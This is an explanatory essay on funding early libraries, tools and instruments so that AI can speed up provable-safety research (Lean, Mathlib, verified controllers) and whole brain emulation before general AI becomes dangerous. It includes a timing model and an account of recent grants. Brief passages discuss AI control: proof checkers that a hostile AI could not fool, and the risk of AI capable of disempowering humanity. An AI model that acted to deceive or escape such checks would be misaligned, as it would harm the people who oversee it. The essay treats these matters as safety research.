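# Investing early so that AI can help provable-safety and brain-emulation research sooner

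## The two research agendas and the proposal to prepare them for AI help

Provable safety and whole brain emulation are two long-running research agendas that some people in AI safety regard as routes to AI that humans can trust. Provable safety, which many proponents call guaranteed safe AI, aims to provide mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave. Whole brain emulation aims to run a computer model that reproduces the internal dynamics of a particular brain. Both need a lot of expert labour, and AI systems have begun to do some of it. Several researchers and funders therefore want to pay now for the libraries, software and instruments that would let AI do more.

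General AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, may become dangerous before either agenda is ready. The proposal depends on whether money spent now can make AI useful to both agendas before general AI becomes dangerous.

### Provable safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world behaves as the model describes, a verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or at least puts a sound bound on the probability that it doesn't.

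For example, a controller might heat a tank of liquid under the specification that the temperature never exceeds 100 degrees. The world model has two rules: with the heater on, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees in a minute, and with the heater off, it does not rise. The controller reads a thermometer once a minute and turns the heater on only if the reading is below 97. The liquid starts at or below 100. If the reading is below 97, the liquid stays below 99 until the next reading. If the reading is 97 or more, the heater is off and the temperature cannot rise. In both cases the liquid stays within the limit for that minute, and the same argument applies to every later minute.

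The argument also assumes that the thermometer is accurate. If it sticks, or sunlight warms the tank, the liquid may overheat even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller proved safe for n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the chance of error is one in ten thousand each minute, a controller proved safe for one day (1,440 minutes) will be safe with probability at least about 87 per cent.

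Engineers routinely write specifications of this kind for automatic controllers, including those in robots and drones. Open-ended systems are harder to specify. A guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would need a formal definition of harm and a model detailed enough to predict how the advice would affect the person who follows it. A simpler stand-in for harm may work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises against it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area, but notes that world models built as sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

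### Why proofs suit machines

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or system meets its specification, with a machine checking the proof. People have done this for whole operating systems. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites the seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, and calls the effort behind it "gargantuan". Nearly all of that effort goes into finding the proof, because checking one takes little work.

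A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Finding a proof therefore means searching an enormous space, whereas a checker only has to confirm that each step of the finished proof follows. For Metamath, one of the older formal systems, the checker is about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Someone who trusts those 300 lines does not need to trust or understand the AI system that found the proof.

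Breaking a proof into pieces shrinks the search for it. In Tegmark and Omohundro's illustration, a long proof with 2²ⁿ candidates becomes two short ones with 2ⁿ candidates each. For n = 20, the total falls from about a trillion candidates to about two million. But somebody must think of the right intermediate result. A library of proved results supplies many such results, which is a large part of the case for building libraries early.

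The main tools here are proof assistants, software in which people or AI systems write proofs in a formal language for a small trusted program to check. The most important one for this subject is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. Lean accepts each line of a proof or indicates an error, according to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026) reports that Lean's large shared library, Mathlib, held 281,979 theorems and 133,810 definitions in July 2026, and that 772 people had contributed. Three years earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro put the number of theorems in Lean at over 100,000. The two counts may not cover quite the same material, but the number of theorems has clearly grown.

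A library of this size takes a lot of work to maintain, because new material on one branch of mathematics has to fit the names and conventions of all the others. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) describes how reviewers must approve every contribution, automated checks called linters catch departures from the library's conventions, and maintainers work through a backlog of old code that needs repair. AI already does some work of this kind elsewhere. *Lean Pool* (2026) presents a separate archive of formal mathematics that AI maintains, with 7,043 source files and only 18 human accounts contributing code.

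AI can translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language (autoformalisation) and search for proofs. For the search, a team may use either a specialised prover, which is an AI model trained to write formal proofs, or a general-purpose model, which is a frontier language model whose training did not centre on formal proof. The general-purpose model runs inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, feedback and a working procedure. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a loop in which a translator and a prover improve together. The translator turns text into formal statements, the prover tries to prove them, and each proof that passes the checker becomes training material. The loop needs existing formal mathematics to start.

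Mathlib is a library of mathematics, but a guarantee about an AI system concerns software, hardware and their surroundings. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore also ask for a large database of correct programs, each with a formal specification and a proof that the program meets it.

### Whole brain emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. It calls a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make up an answer, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the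 state of the writer's brain.

The work forms a chain, and AI contributes very unevenly along it.

| Step | What happens | What AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Technicians chemically fix the brain after death | Little; this is laboratory chemistry |
| Image | They slice or expand the tissue and image it finely enough to show synapses, the junctions between neurons | Little so far; microscopes and handling set the pace |
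| Trace | Software aligns the images and follows each neuron through them | AI already does this at scale |
| Proofread | People correct the errors that automated tracing leaves | Better tracing leaves fewer errors, but people remain necessary |
| Functionalise | Researchers work out the rules by which the mapped neurons compute and change | Machine-learning methods help fit models, where data exist |
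| Run | A computer runs the model, ideally connected to a real or simulated body | Chips of the kind used for AI do the computing; memory is the main limit for mammals |

The steps from preserving to proofreading make up connectomics, the mapping of neurons and their synapses. The finished map is called a connectome. Functionalisation usually also needs recordings of brain activity, which researchers must make while the animal is alive.

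Proofreading is the clearest example of what AI can change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the LessWrong forum, uses a figure of 3.5 hours of expert correction per neuron, taken from a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, correcting the 86 billion neurons of a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods have cut key errors by a factor of ten or more, which brings the cost of proofreading such volumes down to roughly that of imaging them.

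AI will not speed up the physical steps in the same way. The LessWrong essay estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and that chemical preparation alone would take several weeks however good the software is. Its author worked out many of the numbers with an AI model and presents them as rough, so they are better read as order-of-magnitude estimates than as a plan.

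Functionalisation is the least certain link. Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds, but much less well how its connections change over hours and days, changes that learning and memory depend on. These changes are hard to measure because imaging a synapse in full detail destroys it, so nobody can image it again a day later. Zanichelli and colleagues add that datasets joining structure and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, even in the roundworm *C. elegans*.

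### The safety case and the problem of lateness

Provable safety is attractive because the check does not depend on the good intentions of the system being checked. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI system write both the code and the proof, but never the proof-checker, so even a hostile system could not pass off a false theorem. The protection extends only to what the specification and the world model cover, as with the sunlight on the tank.

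The case for emulation is looser. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes it as a way to make software intelligence "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". But a faithful copy would only be about as trustworthy as the person copied, and an unfaithful one might be less so. The LessWrong essay compares the effect of slightly wrong learning rules to that of chronic drug exposure, where the person is still recognisable but their learning, emotional regulation and personality have shifted.

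Both agendas look likely to arrive later than powerful AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible and so concentrates on safeguards that developers can easily add to current machine-learning methods. Ambitious provable safety would take more than such additions. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful verified programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, and they concede that one route to such programs, in which an AI system rewrites its own knowledge as code, might work only after general AI exists. The gap is wider for emulation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a sympathetic account, calls human-scale emulation within our lifetime "a monumental task", while the LessWrong essay expects general AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten.

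Proponents answer that these dates assume human labour. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers could train an AI system to near-expert skill in verification without giving it dangerous abilities, by restricting it to mathematics and computer science and letting it act only on a theorem prover. If that is right, AI can help with this research before it becomes generally dangerous, though the gap will be much shorter if the best provers turn out to be general-purpose models. They also recommend a portfolio that would be useful at any date, since narrow results such as verified sensors or remote kill switches would have value even if the larger programme failed.

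### What early money buys

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* proposes speeding up the protective uses of AI in general, for instance by curating the datasets that automated safety research would need. Dougherty (2025), in *forethought's new post is pretty GSAI pilled (not in those words)*, thought the proposal needed only slight broadening to include guaranteed safe AI and formal verification. Omohundro expects AI soon to produce verified systems quickly and cheaply, and urges people to prepare for this. For brain emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues want long-term funding for organisations that can build pipelines, tools and datasets at a scale that academic laboratories rarely manage.

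The money can go to datasets and libraries, such as a collection of verified programs, Mathlib, or maps and recordings of the same small brain. It can go to tools such as proof assistants, benchmarks, and tracing and proofreading software. Or it can go to physical infrastructure, meaning microscopes and tissue-handling lines for emulation, and tamper-resistant chips and sensors for provable safety.

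The claim that this preparation works can mean three things. The weakest is that the inputs improved, which more theorems in Mathlib or fewer errors per traced neuron would establish.

A stronger claim is that the agenda itself will be completed earlier because of the investment. The time gained is the counterfactual acceleration. It can be zero even when the inputs improve greatly, either because something else was delaying the agenda or because someone would have supplied the same input in time anyway. The roundworm is an example of the first problem, since researchers have had its connectome for nearly four decades and still can't faithfully emulate the whole worm.

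The safety argument depends on the strongest claim, that the agenda comes earlier relative to general AI. Suppose an investment brings a protective capability forward by *a* months and dangerous general AI forward by *b* months. The differential acceleration is *a* − *b*. If spending brings verification forward by six months and general AI by eight, verification has a counterfactual acceleration of six months, but its timing relative to general AI is two months worse. A positive difference also doesn't guarantee that the protective capability arrives first. If emulation would otherwise come ten years after general AI, a net gain of one year leaves it nine years late, and the investment then has to be justified by partial results or by what it makes possible afterwards.

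People disagree even about whether the difference would be good or bad. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a complete emulation would help greatly, but that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would mostly advance AI capabilities. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers the same worry about AI applications in general and finds that some, such as automated negotiation tools, seem peripheral to core AI progress. Proof-writing systems are harder to classify, because skill at formal reasoning may carry over to many other tasks.

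## How early investment could change the timing

The case for changing the order in which technologies arrive is older than today's AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the strategy its usual name, differential technological development. Bostrom thought a ban on any feasible technology with large commercial potential would probably fail, but that people could still influence how fast different technologies advanced, and perhaps which came first. He therefore wanted to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many independent powers could build them.

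Bostrom saw little safety benefit in getting nanotechnology before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The main exception was if it mattered that superintelligence came about through brain emulation, which he called uploading, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. Today's funders of brain mapping reason similarly when they pay for an enabling technology in the hope of having a safer route to powerful AI sooner.

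Vitalik Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) describes a related programme, whose name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to build technologies that protect better than they destroy, without giving more power to a central authority. The criticism he found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They argued that if general AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, speeding up the good technologies won't be enough, and governments must also slow the dangerous ones. In response, Buterin proposed legal liability and, if something stronger proved necessary, hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Such a pause would also delay the AI systems that verification and brain mapping need, though people could use the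 time to prepare data and instruments.

Both programmes assume that funders can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts they can do this reliably for long-run effects. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, and Nielsen suspects few people would do so now. Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators revisit such classifications regularly. Brain mapping seems a good candidate for review because people disagree about what a half-finished emulation would do. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*,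 are more hopeful about the strategy and think it can inform government research budgets and philanthropy.

### Why a small head start might matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, writing for the research organisation Forethought in March 2025, applied this way of thinking to AI applications that could reduce catastrophic risks. They focused on speeding up these applications, partly because this doesn't require consensus. Anyone with money or skill can start, whereas a developer who holds back from a profitable technology may see a competitor develop it instead.

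They accept that markets will supply many valuable applications soon after AI becomes capable of them, so nobody should expect to gain decades. But markets take time, and AI is growing so fast that there are more opportunities than people pursuing them. Early investment may bring an obviously profitable application forward by only a few weeks or months, but it may gain many months or even years for one that is less profitable, harder to envision or held up by something other than AI.

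By this standard, early investment has less room to change the timing of proof search than of much of the rest of provable safety. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and learns from its scores, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI companies therefore have their own reasons to improve at proofs, but less obvious reasons to write a formal model of a power station or to record the activity of a fish's brain before it is sliced.

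Even a few months could matter at a time of rapid progress. Suppose AI that finds serious flaws in unverified software will arrive in January, and AI that can verify the same software cheaply in March. Bringing verification forward by three months, to December, would give defenders a one-month head start. This only works if the two dates are already close, which is much more plausible for a narrow verification tool than for an emulated human brain.

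Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which such help would be most useful, when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity. Carlsmith is unsure whether people will be able to benefit from this period, especially for long. Early investment might make it start sooner by making weaker systems useful. When it ends depends on how quickly general capabilities advance and what countermeasures people have by then.

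Forethought also distinguishes applications of AI from paradigms, the underlying ways of building AI. A proof-writing assistant is an application, while an AI whose every action must pass a verifier, or one made by emulating a brain, would be a new paradigm. A push for a paradigm might have longer-lasting effects, because people build on existing foundations. It could also be very expensive, since the dominant paradigms often come from wealthy companies, and it may affect overall AI progress more than a push for one application would. The argument from small head starts therefore supports tools for the two agendas better than the agendas as complete alternatives to current AI.

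### Four ways to bring AI help forward

Forethought describes four things that early investors can work on: data and evaluation, scaffolding and further training, the allocation of computing power, and barriers outside AI. All four have fairly direct counterparts in both Lean and connectomics, though the essay doesn't discuss either.

A model learns a task more easily when it has good examples and an automatic way to score its attempts. Lean already scores formal proofs well by accepting or rejecting each one, but methods for scoring whether a formal statement means what its author intended are much weaker. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. A useful benchmark might contain hundreds of such faulty specifications and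 score whether an AI system notices the missing condition. Forethought suggests that offering a prize for a better benchmark may sometimes help more than collecting data directly.

In connectomics, proofreaders' corrections can serve as training examples because each one pairs an error with the right answer. A laboratory that publishes only the finished map throws this information away. For research in general, Forethought similarly recommends collecting working notes and other intermediate products for future training. For functionalisation, researchers could withhold some activity recordings from a mapped animal and score a model on how well it predicts them.

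Scaffolding and further training get more out of an existing model. In formal proof, a scaffold can search Mathlib for relevant results, return Lean's error messages to the model and divide a long proof into intermediate results. A team can also train the model further in the loop that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch. In connectomics, a scaffold might direct an AI system to places where a traced neuron ends abruptly or branches implausibly, and let it inspect the images there before it proposes a correction. Forethought thinks such work can be worthwhile even if the next generation of models makes it obsolete, provided it helps during a critical period or produces data that remains useful.

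Computing power will matter more as AI takes over more of the research. Proof search can use a lot of it, because a system can try many proofs in parallel. Persuading an AI company in advance to reserve computing power for verification could therefore affect how much gets done in a short period. Tracing a brain from images also takes computing power, particularly if researchers repeat the tracing whenever the software improves.

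The remaining barriers lie outside AI. In verification, there may be too few engineers who can write a good specification, and a regulator may not know what to do with a machine-checked proof. Connectomics needs microscopes, tissue-handling lines, storage and technicians. All of these take a long time to buy, build or train, and without them nobody could use a capable AI system for this research as soon as it appears.

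### A simple model of the timing

The model below is an original illustration with made-up hours and dates, and does not come from Forethought or any other source. It treats AI help with a given job as arriving at the later of two dates. On the capability date, models become able to do the job with the tools available. On the readiness date, the tools, data and trained users are in place. If C is the capability date and R is the readiness date, the arrival date is:

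A = max(C, R)

Suppose the job is to verify a certain kind of control software. Models can currently handle verification tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours, and this length doubles every four months. With existing tools, AI help becomes useful once models can handle 128-hour tasks. That is three doublings away, so the capability date is month 12.

Suppose a funder now pays for a better library and scaffold, which do some of the work and split the rest into smaller pieces. Models then need to handle tasks of only 32 hours, a quarter of the earlier length. They reach this after one doubling, at month 4, which is two doublings, or eight months, sooner than without the investment. In general, if the length doubles every *d* months and the investment divides the required length by *k*, the capability arrives *d* × log₂(*k*) months earlier. With a doubling time of 89 days, the gain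 in this example would be 178 days, or about six months.

All of this assumes that readiness comes early enough. The next table keeps the four-month doubling time and varies only the readiness date.

| Readiness date | Arrival with existing tools | Arrival with better tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | Month 12 | Month 4 | 8 months |
| Month 10 | Month 12 | Month 10 | 2 months |
| Month 14 | Month 14 | Month 14 | None |

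In the last case the tools are as good as in the first, but nobody is ready to use them before month 14. Spending on readiness alone can likewise be limited by the tools. If the funder only brings readiness forward from month 14 to month 8, help arrives at month 12, because the models are not capable enough before then. That is a gain of two months. If the funder invests in both, help arrives at month 8, and the gain of six months is three times the total from making each investment alone. An evaluation that credits each grant only with what it would achieve alone can badly undervalue the combination.

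Faster AI progress strengthens the case for spending on readiness. With the 89-day doubling time, models reach 128 hours just before month 9 even with the existing tools. If readiness comes at month 10, the better tools save no time, though they saved two months under the slower doubling time. Faster model improvement doesn't make microscopes and trained engineers available sooner unless AI also speeds up the building and training.

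For the safety argument, doublings in task length may be a better measure than months. Suppose general AI becomes dangerous when models can handle 64-hour tasks of this kind. With existing tools, AI can start helping with verification one doubling after that point, but with better tools it can start one doubling before, provided readiness does not come later than the capability. Better tools reverse the order whatever the doubling time, but a shorter doubling time leaves less time to do the verification before the danger begins.

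The model estimates when AI can start to help, which may be long before the agenda is complete. A team might use that help to finish all its proofs by month 10 and still have to wait until month 30 for a laboratory to certify the sensors that the proofs rely on. Finishing the proofs eight months earlier would then not complete the system any sooner.

### How reliable the doubling times are

Both doubling times in the example come from work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes people. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for a longer series that begins with GPT-2. With a doubling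 time of 196 days, cutting the required task length to a quarter would gain about 13 months.

Halving a task's length may not be equally useful at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, the relation was close to a straight line. A scaffold that cuts a task from 24 minutes to 6 may therefore gain almost nothing. The example's cut from 128 hours to 32, also fourfold, is more likely to help if the straight line continues that far.

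The size of the gain may be easier to estimate than the capability date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, that moves the capability date by nearly five months each way. Someone could therefore know fairly well how far a tool brings the capability date forward and still not know whether readiness will come later. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that could change the doubling time as well.

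A bigger difficulty is that the trend comes mostly from software tasks that a computer can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), an update METR published in November 2026, included work requiring more judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A computer can check the results of proof search, but deciding what a safety specification should contain is much closer to the tasks on which the models did badly. Better proving tools could make writing the specification the slower part of the job.

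Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that AI is progressing much more slowly on messy work inside companies than METR's chart suggests. By his reading of OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that its systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from the chart implied. This would not necessarily weaken the case for investment. If task length took a year to double, the better tools in the example would bring AI help forward by two years, although that help would arrive after one year instead of four months.

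Other evidence points to faster progress. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez reports on METR's 11-week review of internal data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI.) METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time in the example shortened in the same proportion, the eight-month gain would fall to about four months, with a range of just under three to about six. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's view that AI caused most of the speed-up, so outsiders can't yet judge how long this pace is likely to last.

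### Whether the next model erases the gain

Even if an investment makes AI useful eight months sooner, a better model will eventually do the same job without the new tools. In the example, this happens at month 12. After that, the only remaining benefit is the work people did during those eight months.

Forethought's appendices give several reasons why early investment might make little lasting difference. Companies may supply the same thing anyway, or respond to a grant by moving their own money elsewhere, so that total funding soon returns to what it would have been. Later AI may reproduce the early work at very little cost. A change in how AI works can also make an investment irrelevant, as when deep learning replaced older automated translation tools.

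According to the appendices, even a temporary gain can be valuable if it comes at a crucial time or compounds. Markets may take a year or two to adjust, and funders can choose work that markets neglect or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments on biological time-scales. Where a technology is changing quickly, Forethought prefers general investments, such as high-quality datasets, to scaffolding improvements designed for one model.

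The objection is stronger the more easily later systems could catch up. Suppose AI systems spend months 4 to 12 proving results for a verified software library, and that from month 12 everyone has systems that work ten times as fast. A team that starts at month 12 can reproduce the eight months of work in about 24 days, so the earlier start brings the finished library forward by only that much, even though AI help arrived eight months sooner. If researchers instead spend those eight months recording how the connections in a living animal's brain change, a team that starts later will also need eight months, however good its models are.

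This complicates the preference for datasets. A library of proofs is likely to outlast any scaffold, because a new model can read the old proofs. But the library may lose its value if the new model could have written them easily, and AI already maintains at least one archive of formal mathematics. Recordings from living animals are safer from this problem, and records of what engineers intended their specifications to mean probably are too, because later systems can't recover information that nobody wrote down. Proofs are a better investment when someone needs the verified software immediately, or when the proofs speed up the next round of work.

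### Measuring the months gained

A model like this can rule out some claims. If users' readiness is clearly the later date, better tools alone won't make AI help arrive sooner. If a company would have released an equivalent dataset a month later, funding the dataset can't have saved much more than a month. But we can't use the model to determine how much a particular tool shortens the required task, when users will be ready, or what other funders would have done. Forethought's argument has the same limitation because it describes plausible mechanisms but reports no measurements of the time gained.

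Part of the measurement is fairly simple. Researchers could give the same model a set of new verification tasks, sorted by how long skilled people need for them, and run it with and without the tool under test. If the model completes half of the 8-hour tasks alone and half of the 32-hour tasks with the tool, the tool has quadrupled the length of task it can complete half the time. Researchers should then repeat the test on the next model. If that model reaches 16 hours alone and still only 32 with the tool, the tool's advantage has fallen from a factor of four to a factor of two. The computing budget must be the same in both conditions, or gains from extra attempts may be mistaken for gains from the tool. For connectomics, researchers could give proofreaders similar blocks of tissue with and without a new tracing system, and compare the hours they need to reach the same accuracy.

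Readiness is harder, because it depends on what people and institutions do over several years. A funder with more good proposals than it can pay for could choose among them by lottery. Suppose 20 groups each propose to formalise a different area of engineering mathematics, and the funder picks ten at random. It would name a milestone for every area in advance, such as the first verified controller that an outside company puts to use, and record when each area reaches it. If the funded areas get there five months earlier on average, that is direct evidence that the funding sped up the work, though with only 20 groups the estimate would be rough. The areas would have to be separate enough that a library built for a funded area doesn't also help an unfunded one.

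The funder would need to keep tracking the ten areas it turned down. If companies formalise most of them within six months, the grants probably gained little time, however good the funded libraries are. A full measurement of differential acceleration would also have to record how much the new libraries helped general AI. A whole agenda is completed at most once, so a lottery cannot test its completion, and even a well-run experiment would measure only the time gained on intermediate steps.

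## What grants for formal mathematics have paid for

Since December 2024, Alex Gerko and the trading firm he founded, XTX Markets, have been the most visible donors to formal mathematics. They have funded datasets, software and staff, which are the inputs that early investors are supposed to fund so that AI can help with research sooner.

The largest commitment is the AI for Math Fund, which XTX set up with Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that designs and runs funds for donors. They launched it on 5 December 2024 with $9.2 million, and on 17 September 2025 they announced $18 million in grants to 29 projects, an average of about $620,000 each. A further $13.5 million, of which $10.5 million is for a second round of grants, then brought the total to $31.5 million. Renaissance Philanthropy's announcement of this further sum is dated 5 March 2025, but the year is almost certainly a misprint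 for 2026, because the text describes the 2025 winners and gives a deadline of 30 March 2026.

Gerko also gave $10 million of his own in July 2025, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a non-profit that develops Lean, received half and will spend it on making Lean easier to use, partly by adding natural language. The other $5 million went to Mathlib and paid for a new support organisation, the Mathlib Initiative. Rute (2024) reports in *Numina 3mil XTX grant to make 1 million formal problems* that XTX had earlier given €3 million to another non-profit, Numina, to collect and publish up to a million formal problems and proofs.

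### Mathematics money and safety money

The stated aim of the AI for Math Fund is faster mathematical discovery. Jasutan's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* reports that Tom Kalil, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, also hopes for better reasoning in AI models and stronger hardware and software security. Stronger security would help provable safety directly, but better reasoning might speed up general AI just as much. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* describes a funded project on AI assistants for Isabelle, another proof assistant. The project's leader, Andrei Popescu, mentions software and hardware verification alongside mathematics.

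Amazon is more explicit about safety. In July 2026 it announced the largest single donation in the Lean FRO's history, which should put it above Gerko's $5 million. Two of its executives told Computer Weekly, in *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, that Lean's most exciting role was in AI agent safety, and ITPro's *Amazon targets agent safety gains with investment in team behind Lean* gives the same motive. By safety they mostly mean keeping an agent within its permissions. Amazon already uses Lean to prove the correctness of the language its customers use to write such permissions, and it sells the product that depends on it. Engineers can specify a rule like "this agent cannot read that database" about as precisely as the limit on a tank's temperature, so this is provable safety, although of a narrow kind.

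Governments fund related work too, so philanthropic gifts are only part of the money available. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA runs expMath, a programme on AI for mathematics, and the National Science Foundation supports research that combines AI with formal methods. The British research agency ARIA set up a programme explicitly aimed at AI safety with £59 million, more than the AI for Math Fund's whole budget.

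### Paid reviewers for Mathlib

Mathlib needs human reviewers even though Lean checks every proof, because somebody has to decide whether the definitions are a good basis for later work. For example, if a contributor proved a result only for the real numbers when it holds far more widely, a reviewer would ask for the general version before other people rely on the narrow one.

In August 2025, *Growing Mathlib* reported around 30 maintainers, who have the final say on contributions. Most also had teaching, administrative or supervision duties. About 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to the library) were open, up about 40 per cent from the 1,065 shown on Mathlib's dashboard in September 2024. Many were waiting for their authors or for some other change. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap*, which covers the year from October 2025, counts about 300 waiting for review, with a median wait of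 around two weeks, and calls this queue the main constraint on Mathlib's growth.

The Initiative paid research mathematicians who already knew Mathlib to work through the queue. Oliver Nash, speaking for the Initiative in the forum thread *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* (Massot, 2025), described it as a group employed to support the library and its maintainers. The Initiative advertised for staff about a month after the gift and launched in September 2025. The maintainers kept control of what enters the library. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mathlib Initiative, Metaprogrammer* advertises a separate post for someone to write linters and similar tools, on the grounds that one person's tool can help any number of users.

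The Initiative wanted contributors to get a response within a week in 90 per cent of review rounds by September 2026. Suppose a piece of mathematics needs six contributions, each of which depends on the one before and goes through three rounds of review. At two weeks a round, contributors would wait 36 weeks in total. At one week a round they would wait 18, which saves about four months. This is close to a best case, because contributors can keep working in their own copy of the library while they wait. But contributions do sometimes wait for one another. Joseph Myers, a regular contributor, explained in Rute's thread that he usually submits a result only after Mathlib has accepted everything it depends on.

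The Initiative could meet this target without mathematics entering Mathlib any sooner. The clock restarts whenever an author resubmits, so faster responses would achieve little if each contribution needed more rounds. More submissions could also lengthen the queue even if the paid team did a great deal of useful work. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* (2026), the blogger thequantummilkman described AI coding tools as one cause of the growing pile of pull requests. The Initiative promised quarterly figures on response times and the size of the queue, but a fair test would also need the number of new submissions and the time from first submission to acceptance.

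The size of the library is an even worse measure. Mathlib grew from 140,000 lines of code in 2020 to 1.9 million in August 2025, before the Initiative launched, so anyone would have expected it to keep growing rapidly without the Initiative.

AI may eventually take over some of the reviewing. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating Tau Ceti, a separate library in which AI systems write all the mathematics and people choose the targets. According to the Lean FRO's plans for late 2026, AI reviewers judge each contribution against published criteria. If they prove as good at this as experienced mathematicians, the paid team will have sped up Mathlib's reviewing only until AI could take over.

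### A link between Mathlib and a number theory database

One of the 29 grants went to David Roe and Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Chris Birkbeck at the University of East Anglia. They are connecting Mathlib to the L-functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB), an online encyclopedia of number theory. MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery* reports that Mathlib holds roughly a hundred thousand proved results, while the LMFDB holds more than a billion concrete statements, most of which would take a great deal of work to formalise.

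The team doesn't plan to formalise them all. It is writing precise Lean definitions of the properties that the database records, and tools that let a Lean user search the database and import an entry as a statement nobody has yet formally proved. A mathematician or an AI system can try many such statements while looking for a proof. Once they find a proof that works, they need to formally prove only the few entries it uses, and until they do, the result is conditional on those entries. Roe argues that this saves a lot of effort because people consider vastly more facts during a search than they use in the finished proof.

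Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains a step of this sort, which depends on a fact about the points on a particular curve. Computer algebra systems verify this fact easily, but Sutherland says nobody could realistically prove it with pencil and paper.

The project was still at an early stage nine months after the award. Its plan, *Lean–LMFDB bridge*, is a self-described rough blueprint that begins with the labels that identify each object in three areas of number theory. In June 2026, Roe (2026) reported in *LMFDB* that some entries linked to Mathlib definitions, and hoped that entries could eventually be downloaded as Lean code. The team held its first workshop that week. According to MIT's *Bridging the LMFDB and Lean*, participants worked on ways to prove that entries are correct, including certificates, which are extra data that make an answer quick to check.

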